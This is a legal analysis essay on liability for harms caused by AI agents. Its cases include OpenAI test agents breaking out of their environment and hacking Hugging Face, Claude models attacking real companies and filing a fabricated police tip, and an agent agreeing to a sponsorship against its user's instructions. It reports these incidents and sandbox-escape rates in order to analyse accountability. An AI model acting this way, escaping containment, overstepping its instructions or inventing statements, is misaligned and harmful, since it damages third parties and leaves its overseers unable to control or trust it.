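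Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can bring a civil suit under section 502. LASST owned none of the computers or data involved, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices, and a practice is unlawful if it violates another statute. LASST can therefore base its claim on a violation of section 502 even though it was not the victim.

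Since California voters tightened the law in 2004, private claimants such as LASST must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff put other projects aside and spent dozens of hours explaining the incident to officials, campaign groups and ordinary people, including at three briefings.

The main precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals, and its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding. California's Supreme Court held that staff time can count as lost money or property if the organisation spent it answering a threat to its existing mission, and not on the lawsuit or preparing for it. The decision let the association's case continue but did not settle who should win.

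LASST reports fewer hours, and OpenAI could argue that it meets neither condition. Briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's ordinary work, OpenAI could say, so nothing was diverted, and a legal advocacy group that studies an incident in detail is preparing to sue over it. LASST would answer that its staff dropped other projects to do this work. This is a decent argument, but it depends on timesheets and on when the group began to plan the suit.

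Suing in a state court probably helps LASST, because California's courts do not have to apply the federal rules on standing, the right to bring a claim. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises a federal case in Hawaii, where Hunt, an AI safety advocate, wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company introduced safety measures. The judge found that he lacked standing. Hunt had alleged harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety, while LASST at least alleges a loss of its own.

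The same indirect loss is also a problem under AB 316, which applies to harm that an AI system caused "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, but people at LASST decided to hold the briefings. The statute preserves arguments about causation, so OpenAI could argue that this decision, not the agents, caused LASST to lose those hours.

Private claimants can't win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST asks for none. It wants injunctions that would stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Axios that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). An order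 in these words might not do that, because it mostly requires OpenAI to obey a law that already binds it. It also repeats the word "knowingly", so if another agent escaped, the parties would argue again about what OpenAI knew. An order to keep test agents on isolated machines, or to stop testing after any breach of containment, would be much easier to enforce.

OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and described the suit as "completely without merit". It did not say in its short public statement which part of the claim it disputes.

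On 12 November, four other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law, asking the same court to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

### Did OpenAI "knowingly" cause the access?

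Even if LASST has standing, it must prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". California's Penal Code defines this as knowing the facts that make the conduct an offence, whether or not the person knows it is illegal. LASST must therefore show, roughly, that OpenAI knew its agents were getting into someone else's computers without permission. This is easier to prove than the intentional access that the federal hacking law requires. As a civil claimant, LASST also needs to show only that its claim is more likely than not to be true. California's phrase "causes to be accessed" also fits a company that launches software better than the federal wording does.

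LASST alleges that the agents themselves knew. Lotz reports that LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

As evidence of what the agents knew, the complaint cites the METR investigation's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But LASST also needs a rule that attributes the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. AB 316 might look like that rule, because if OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, perhaps it must answer for whatever they knew.

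That reads too much into the statute, which bars a defendant from blaming the AI but does not attribute anyone's state of mind to anyone else. OpenAI could still point out, without blaming the AI, that LASST has to prove knowledge and that no human at the company had it.

AB 316 is more useful to LASST on whether OpenAI caused the access. OpenAI built the agents, launched them and gave them their tasks. Without the statute, it might have argued that the agents' own choices broke the chain of causation between the launch and the break-in. That argument is very close to the defense the statute bars, that the AI autonomously caused the harm, so a court should probably reject it. However, the line between it and the causation evidence the statute allows is far from clear.

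LASST bases its claim of human knowledge on what OpenAI saw before the attack. According to the complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software tool, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July.

How much this helps depends on what people knew. Someone who knew only that agents were misusing an internal tool knew of a risk, which is evidence of negligence. Someone who knew that agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, and let the tests continue, would probably have acted knowingly even if they didn't know that Hugging Face was one of those organisations. Someone who releases a computer worm likewise knows that it will enter other people's computers, but not whose.

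The public evidence falls between these. OpenAI says the May warning never reached the managers who dealt with the July outage. The complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared code, but that attack became public only after July. An internal message showing that staff noticed the RubyGems attack at the time would help LASST more than AB 316 can.

If that argument fails, LASST could argue wilful blindness. The doctrine fits better here than in a federal prosecution, because section 502 requires knowledge rather than intent. LASST would still have to find someone at OpenAI who chose not to find out what was happening. The July repairs suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously. The restart two days later looks worse for the company, particularly if it emerges that someone decided not to ask how far the agents had got.

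LASST also makes an unfairness claim, which requires neither a breach of section 502 nor proof that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It argues that OpenAI engages in an unfair practice by making other people bear the cost of its unsafe decisions, and it cites a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence. But California's courts have used several tests of unfairness, and a judge may hesitate to supervise AI testing under such a vague standard.

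### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face owned the computers, so it could itself have sued for damages under section 502. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN on 31 July, "We don't want to." He said the company had about 200 people and lacked the legal resources or the will for a lawsuit, and that AI needed more collaboration (Novak, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, 2026). In the same interview, he called the attack a crime and said the law should hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

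TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for two other things: a full record of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for research on cyber defence. He called OpenAI a good partner and said he was having "good conversations" with the company.

Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $11.9 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. The deal gave Hugging Face more commercial ties to consider, since Fortune (2026) names OpenAI among Nvidia's major customers. Delangue had explained his reluctance a month earlier, so the sale may not have influenced him, but it is unlikely to make the company more willing to sue. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, for what he called "structural reasons", was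 doing nothing.

Delangue's choice was sensible for Hugging Face. A court victory would have clarified the law for everyone, but Hugging Face alone would have paid the lawyers and damaged a useful relationship. Negotiation might bring it computing power, which it wants more than a precedent. Birch might reason the same way if Alder were a supplier it could not easily replace. A legal system that relies on victims to sue will therefore miss some serious incidents, especially between business partners, leaving the law unclear for the next victim.

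Public authorities can act without the victim's cooperation. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and, on 28 September, asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could also act, and its chairman has strong views on the autonomy defence.

### Two other ways to reject the defence

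Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in Austin on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) reports his argument that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had claimed to lose control of a system, records later showed that it had followed instructions. He thinks the FTC can manage with its existing powers, perhaps including those over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

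The claim about the records does not fit the Hugging Face case very well. OpenAI told its agents to attack practice targets, but nobody told them to attack another company. Ferguson's broader point still holds, because even when a chainsaw kicks back, people don't blame the saw. They ask whether the user was careless or the saw was defective. But those questions belong to negligence and product liability, and answering them does not show that anyone knew about the break-in.

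Ferguson does not favour automatic liability either. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service whose customers could use it to produce fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than section 502 sets, and the warnings in May might have met it. But Ferguson was writing about customers who misuse a product, and OpenAI had no customer in this case.

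Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, reject the defence for nearly the opposite reason. In a white paper, they call AI systems "phantom agents" because the systems act in the world but the law does not recognise them as responsible for anything. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, courts cannot see into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to a person or company without making the system a legal person.

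They propose five factors for deciding when to do so:

- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal across obstacles;
- whether its designers meant it to win people's trust;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct;
- how risky the setting was.

The Hugging Face agents would score highly on several of these. They went far beyond their instructions, persisted through repeated barriers, and were taking part in hacking tests without the usual filters. But they were not built to win anyone's trust, and their written reasoning makes them less opaque than many systems.

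This approach could supply the state of mind that AB 316 does not. But the further an agent departs from its instructions, the stronger the case for treating its conduct as intentional, so a company could be liable for an intention that none of its staff had, however careful they were. That is close to strict liability. Counting opacity as a factor is also odd, because a system does not act more intentionally when nobody can explain it. Lee and colleagues note that no court has adopted the factors as a test.

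If a judge followed Gervais and Nay, LASST's best evidence, the agent's description of the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking", could help prove OpenAI's own state of mind. If the judge instead agreed with Ferguson that the agent is only a tool, LASST would have to find an employee who knew.

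## Intrusions and a false police tip by Anthropic's models: negligence and foreseeability

A victim can sue for negligence if the defendant should have seen the risk and took too little care, even if no employee knew about a break-in. Negligence is therefore the most natural claim for outsiders affected by two sets of incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in July and October 2026.

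### What the models did

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. In each test, the model was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was also told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

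In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In a third test, an unreleased research model got into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

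In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, and revised its explanation. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models seemed to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless, meaning they tended to keep working on a task even when this could lead to harm.

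Other developers had similar accidents. A Meta model exploited a security hole in another company's service during testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reports that Meta blamed its evaluation partner. OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two of its outside testers. At Irregular, a fictional target again shared its name with a real website, which an OpenAI model broke into. The other tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, had deliberately given its agents internet access. The agents took 19 actions against outsiders, including creating fake online identities, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI says its model was involved in two of the 19.

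Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the police tip, which did not come from a hacking test, among several cases in which models submitted forms they should not have or got around website restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page gave no description of the killer, and submitted the form on 18 July. Anthropic noticed on 28 September and told the police in early October.

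### Suing over an intrusion

Suppose the company whose name the test designers had accidentally reused sues Anthropic. It must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Anthropic would have difficulty denying that it owed outsiders any duty. It foreseeably put them at risk by telling a capable model to attack computers and running it without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. A court may define the duty more narrowly if the victim lost only money.

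To show breach, the company could quote Anthropic's own report, which lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the faulty configuration. That would help it defend against a charge of intentional hacking, but in a negligence case the jury would ask whether a careful company would have checked the configuration.

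Anthropic could also argue that the mistake was Irregular's, since clients are not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. The injured company would therefore be wise to sue both firms, and to argue that Anthropic was itself careless because it relied on an assurance it could have tested.

Causation looks straightforward if the claim is about the internet connection, because Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A claim that Anthropic should have given the models better information would be harder to prove. Anthropic reran parts of the recorded tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had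 authorised the attack. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might therefore have protected the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, but perhaps not the victims of Mythos 5.

Experts can rerun a model hundreds of times with one precaution added to see whether it would have prevented the harm. Courts rarely have evidence of this kind, because nobody can put a careless driver back on the same road to see whether a warning sign would have stopped him. However, the experts have to rerun the model in a simulation, and the results give a probability rather than an answer about the original run.

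Damage may be the hardest element to establish. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted some records, so the company may have had to pay investigators, restore its files and reassure its customers. These losses are financial, and victims generally cannot recover pure economic loss in negligence. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the US Supreme Court refused to compensate the firm that had hired the ship and lost the use of it for two weeks. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court also denied compensation to local businesses that lost customers after a leak drove thousands of residents from their homes.

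Judges adopted the rule because one accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, as one person's loss leads to another's. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked is not a distant victim of that sort, since the model broke into the company's own computers. The company would argue that its data was property and that deleting the records damaged it. Courts disagree on this, and the argument is weaker for data that the model only copied, because the company still has the originals. There are exceptions, chiefly where the two sides had a special relationship, as an accountant has with a client, but the company had never dealt with Anthropic.

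The rule matters more for AI agents than for most machines. A defective car can injure people, but when an AI agent that works through a computer causes harm, it usually does so by destroying data, spending money or interrupting a business. A court could find that a developer owed some care, failed to take it and caused the loss, and still award the victim nothing. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient was injured as a result, the rule would not bar the patient's claim.

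### Suing over the tip

In the police tip case, by contrast, carelessness is easy to argue but there is no damage. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in anywhere, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. A model that performs tasks on random webpages will eventually come to a form that matters. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. Anthropic could have blocked submissions on live sites with very little effort.

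But Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police found the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them. Negligence law compensates people for harm, not for exposure to risk. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may have to pay a fine but owes no damages.

If detectives had spent a week on the tip, the city would have lost money, and the rule on pure economic loss would be an obstacle to recovering it. Many American courts also refuse to let a public body recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary.

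A man arrested because he lived on the street named in the tip would have a better claim. Anthropic might argue that the police chose to arrest him, but the tip form exists so that police can act on tips. Many courts are also reluctant to allow negligence claims against people who mistakenly report someone to the police, because they do not want to discourage honest witnesses. That concern carries little weight here because there was no real witness.

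### This act, or some unauthorised act?

All these claims depend on foreseeability and, as with Birch's archive, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how generally it is described, which lawyers call the level-of-generality problem. Many people would have predicted that a model allowed to act freely on random websites would submit something false to somebody, but hardly anyone would have predicted that it would send detectives an invented memory of a stranger near a murder scene.

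In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024), a law professor at Drexel University, argues for the general description. Lior divides the risks of AI into three categories. Courts are familiar with the first, misuse by people. The second, malfunction, usually causes the kind of damage one would expect. The third, alignment failure, in which the system pursues goals other than those people gave it, is the difficult one. Experts constantly warn about these failures, but it is very hard to say in advance which one will occur.

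Lior thinks it is fair to hold companies to the general warning because they sell the technology knowing that the problem is inherent in it. If courts required the exact failure to be foreseeable, a company could always reply that nobody can predict alignment failures in detail, and companies would be least likely to be held liable for their least predictable systems. Lior adds that American law leaves the choice to the "judgment and common sense" of the judge or jury, who need only find that the harm resulted from the general sort of risk a reasonable person would have guarded against.

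A defendant could fairly object that this description is broad enough to cover any harm. Lior cites the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the earth making them, and concludes that such a catastrophe is foreseeable too. If "AI may do something harmful" is specific enough, every harm by an AI agent is foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement rules out no claims over such harms.

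Tort law limits the description by asking what made the conduct careless. In a standard example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot. He was careless because the child might shoot someone, not because guns are heavy, so he is not liable for the bruised foot. Leaving the hacking tests connected to the internet was careless because a model might attack real systems, and Opus 4.7 attacked one. Letting a model submit forms on live websites was careless because it might give false information to people who would rely on it, which describes the tip quite well. If the model had instead filled in so many forms that it ran up a huge electricity bill for the building's landlord, he would have to show that some other conduct was careless.

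This test supports Lior's conclusion in both of Anthropic's cases, and it keeps the description from becoming limitless. It also shows why a company's explanation of an accident matters. If the intrusions were an operational failure, as Anthropic said in July, foreseeability is easy to show, because a model told to attack whatever it can reach will attack real systems if it can reach them. If they came from a flaw in the model's reasoning, as Anthropic partly concluded in September, it could argue that the flaw was new. It would have trouble arguing this, because it also reported that it had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in documents published with earlier models.

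There were also related warnings before the police tip. O'Reilly recounts that Claude models in earlier experiments had tried to contact the police when researchers asked them to do something that might be illegal. A claimant would argue that these experiments showed Anthropic that its models might contact the police unasked. Anthropic would argue that reporting an apparent crime is very different from filling in a form with made-up text. Anthropic's description fits a claim by the arrested man better, because the danger to him came from the made-up text rather than from contacting the police.

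The general description is much less useful when several parties were careless, as Yao objects. Suppose a jury finds that both Anthropic and Irregular should have expected a model to attack outsiders. It still has no basis for deciding whether Irregular should pay more because it built the environment or Anthropic because it supplied the model and did not check. Lior would hold everyone with enough control over the system jointly and severally liable, which protects the victim but leaves the two firms to dispute their shares. Dividing liability is harder with more parties, as at the AI Security Institute, where the tester had opened the internet connection on purpose and models from two developers took part.

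### What a careful developer knows now

Courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. The false tip was submitted on 18 July, two days after Hugging Face announced its intrusion and three days before OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible. The AI Security Institute started its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's statement. A court would therefore expect more care from the institute than from someone who ran the same test in January. The institute could answer that it had named several systems as off limits and that it contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. But it had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

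The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after Anthropic's first disclosure that two reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". After the later reports from Meta and from OpenAI's testers, a developer can hardly claim it never imagined a model leaving its test environment.

Developers have also begun to publish how often their models misbehave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier built a replica of a faulty hacking test like those in the July report. In that replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts,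 and two newer models were willing to in roughly 30%.

Harm that occurs at a rate of 3.1% is still foreseeable, and a careful company plans for it. The lower rate does change how much care is reasonable. If Alder had given deletion rights to an agent with a rate of 39%, Birch's lawyers would ask why it had used that agent at all, whereas at 3.1% they would ask about backups and approvals. Neither figure is the chance of an accident in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately weakened the environment.

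Publishing such a figure gives claimants evidence that the company knew of the danger, and Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage companies from measuring or publishing. But keeping a measured rate secret offers limited protection, because a claimant can usually demand the company's internal documents once a lawsuit begins, and a hidden rate looks worse than a published one. A company that does not measure can argue that it did not know, but this argument weakens as competitors test their models, because a jury may conclude that a careful developer would have done the same. Publication can also help the defence, since a company that warned its customers can argue that they should have taken precautions too.

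Telling the victims creates a more direct risk of being sued. The two organisations Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so they could hardly have sued if Anthropic had kept silent. According to Bot Mutiny, Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had guessed its way into three companies' websites in May until the Wall Street Journal approached the company. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents and said it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

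Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow on this point, a claimant cannot use a company's later repairs to prove that it was careless earlier. A claimant could not, for example, use Anthropic's decision in October to turn off live internet access for its internal tests as proof that it should have done so in July. The rule is less likely to cover a public statement about what would have prevented an accident, so lawyers may advise companies to announce the repair without explaining how the accident could have been prevented, which is what other developers most need to know.

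### How much care is enough

American judges sometimes assess reasonable care by weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that its owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). This test, B < P × L, is known as the Hand formula. When a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, the comparison is between its burden and the expected loss it prevents.

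Suppose a developer plans a test with a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss to outsiders. The expected loss is $1 million. The developer can spend $0.5 million to isolate the test better and cut the chance to 0.2%. Spending another $0.3 million on a further precaution would remove the remaining risk.

| | Cost of precautions | Expected loss to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
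| Better isolation | $0.5m | $0.2m | $0.7m |
| Both precautions | $0.8m | $0 | $0.8m |

The developer is careless if it does not isolate the test, because it saves $0.5 million at an expected cost to others of $0.8 million. Leaving out the second precaution is not careless, because that precaution costs $0.3 million and prevents only $0.2 million of expected loss. If 500 developers each ran such a test with reasonable care, they should expect one $100 million accident among them. In this example of Matthias's gap, the victims would bear the whole loss, however much evidence they had, because nobody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm outsiders.

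The remaining $0.2 million risk to outsiders also affects which tests developers run. A developer has reason to run a test worth $0.6 million to it, since isolation costs only $0.5 million. But including that risk brings the total cost to $0.7 million, which is more than the test is worth. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the risk as well.

Real cases lack such precise figures. If the chance of an accident without isolation were 0.6% instead of 1%, isolation would prevent only $0.4 million of expected loss, and the developer could reasonably skip it. Few experts could tell those two probabilities apart. Lior, who otherwise defends existing doctrine, similarly argues that nobody agrees on which precautions are available, how likely the harms are or how bad they would be. She concludes that negligence is not, for now, the right way to measure liability for harm by AI. She expects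 courts to begin with strict liability, as they have with other new technologies, and to relax it as the risks become better known.

This goes too far for the July intrusions. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That risk looks too small to justify much effort for a single run, but Anthropic was running the tests in great numbers, and checking the connection once would have protected every run that used the same environment. A jury would not need a precise probability to find that check worth the effort. The formula is harder to apply to Mythos 5's reasoning, because Anthropic looked for a single root cause and found none, so nobody can say how much effort a fix would have taken.

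The rule on pure economic loss distorts the calculation too. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million is financial loss that the courts will not compensate. A developer that skips the isolation is still careless by Hand's test, but its expected damages are now only $0.4 million, less than the $0.5 million it saves. Strict liability would not change this unless it also covered those losses.

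## An unwanted sponsorship and a deleted database: contract law

Courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss in negligence cases, but most contract claims are for that kind of loss. Someone who breaks a contract usually owes the other party the money it would have made if he had kept his promise, and being careful is no defense. A victim who has a contract with the right company may therefore not need to prove fault. But an AI agent can also commit its user to a contract he never wanted.

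### The Davos deal

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny start-up in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the agent found and texted people connected with the event, and secured a slot after a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. It also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

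The dispute seems to have ended there, without a court deciding whether he owed the full price. A court would first have asked whether there was a contract. Judges generally decide this by what a reasonable person reading the messages would have understood. "We accept the package at 24,000 francs" makes a contract, while "we'd love to sponsor, please send the paperwork" probably doesn't. Suppose the messages were clear enough to make a contract.

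If a human assistant had sent them, agency law would decide whether they bound Heyneman. An assistant has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes her principal wants. One who knew that Heyneman did not want to spend this much would have had no actual authority to buy a sponsorship. But his instructions may have been less clear. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, told CBS News in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. An assistant whose boss said "get me on that stage whatever it takes" and also "keep it cheap" could reasonably have concluded either that he would pay for a sponsorship or that he wouldn't.

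Even without actual authority, the assistant could bind Heyneman through apparent authority. This exists when something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that she may make the deal. A company that gives a man the title of purchasing manager can't disown the orders he places by pointing to a spending limit its suppliers never heard about. Heyneman did less, since he only let the agent send messages for him. If the businessman thought Heyneman was typing, he had no reason to ask about authority. If he knew he was dealing with software, a court might expect him to have checked before relying on it for 24,000 francs.

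Under American law, however, an AI agent cannot have either kind of authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of case law, explains that a computer program cannot be a legal agent because it cannot hold rights or duties. It treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

This makes Heyneman's position worse. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 in an online order for chairs has ordered 100 chairs, whatever budget he had in mind. A contract depends on what the messages appeared to mean, not on what anyone privately intended, so treating an AI agent as a tool helps the other party to the contract, whereas in hacking law it helps the defendant.

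Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts should apply agency law to such software anyway. Users could then escape deals that went beyond any authority the software appeared to have. When a principal escapes a human agent's deal this way, the agent must usually compensate the person she misled about her authority. But an AI agent has no money, so if Heyneman escaped, the Forum's organisers would have nobody to claim from unless the software's provider agreed to pay.

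### The law of electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, addresses part of this problem. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without an individual reviewing what it does. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if no individual knew of the terms. The drafters had vending systems and automatic ordering in mind, but in their official comments they also anticipated software that learns from experience and devises its own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition.

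Section 14 prevents Heyneman from arguing that there was no contract because he was asleep, but it doesn't establish that the agent's promise was his. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) leaves the same question open, because it protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The comments to UETA suggest that an electronic agent's acts count as those of the person who uses it, since they describe the agent as that person's tool.

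UETA lets an individual cancel some mistaken transactions, but only if they made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to correct it. This would help a shopper who typed the wrong number into a website with no confirmation page. Heyneman had the opposite problem, because his own electronic agent made the error while dealing with a human.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that comes closer to his situation. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

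Heyneman would probably fail this test. An agent negotiating for a place at an expensive event might well agree to pay for one, and the businessman seems to have had no reason to suspect from the price that something was wrong. If the agent had offered 2.4 million francs for a coffee, he would have known, and could not have held Heyneman to the deal. The exception protects users against people who exploit a malfunction, but much less against an ordinary bad bargain. It has no legal force until a country enacts it.

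A Swiss court applying its own law might divide the loss between the two sides. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, someone who by mistake promises much more than he intended can withdraw. If he was careless, he must compensate the other side for what it lost by relying on the deal, unless it knew or should have known of the mistake. If the court treated the agent's message as Heyneman's own mistaken promise, he might owe the organisers for a banner they had already printed, but not the full 24,000 francs. That seems sensible, since he chose to let software negotiate unsupervised and the organisers had little reason to doubt its message.

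### Promises made by a company's chatbot

A company that invites customers to rely on its software is in a weaker position than Heyneman. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, allowed no claims after travel.

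Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an early version of the autonomy defence. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

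The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements. It did not find that the chatbot had changed the contract. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception to the rule on pure economic loss, because a company has a special relationship with a customer who relies on its statements. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the reasoning is hard to fault, because Air Canada put the chatbot on its site so that customers would ask it questions instead of telephoning.

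The same reasoning would cover an AI agent that a company puts in charge of sales. If the agent offers a customer a refund, the company would struggle to argue that only its human staff can make such offers. The company could protect itself by stating clearly that a person must confirm any refund, because the customer could then not reasonably rely on the agent's offer alone.

### Mistakes when nobody chose the price

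Heyneman might also argue that the sponsorship was a mistake. Courts rarely release someone from a contract because he alone was mistaken, but many will if the other side knew of the mistake and took advantage of it. The leading case on applying that rule to software is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written the program to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if it could not find enough market prices. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some of its systems after a password change, and the normal offers disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers' loans were no longer safe and automatically bought ether for those customers from B2C2, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next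 day, and B2C2 sued.

No human on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. A majority of four to one chose Boonen's, because he had written the program that made B2C2's offers. They asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price and had meant to profit from that. The court found that he had not, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

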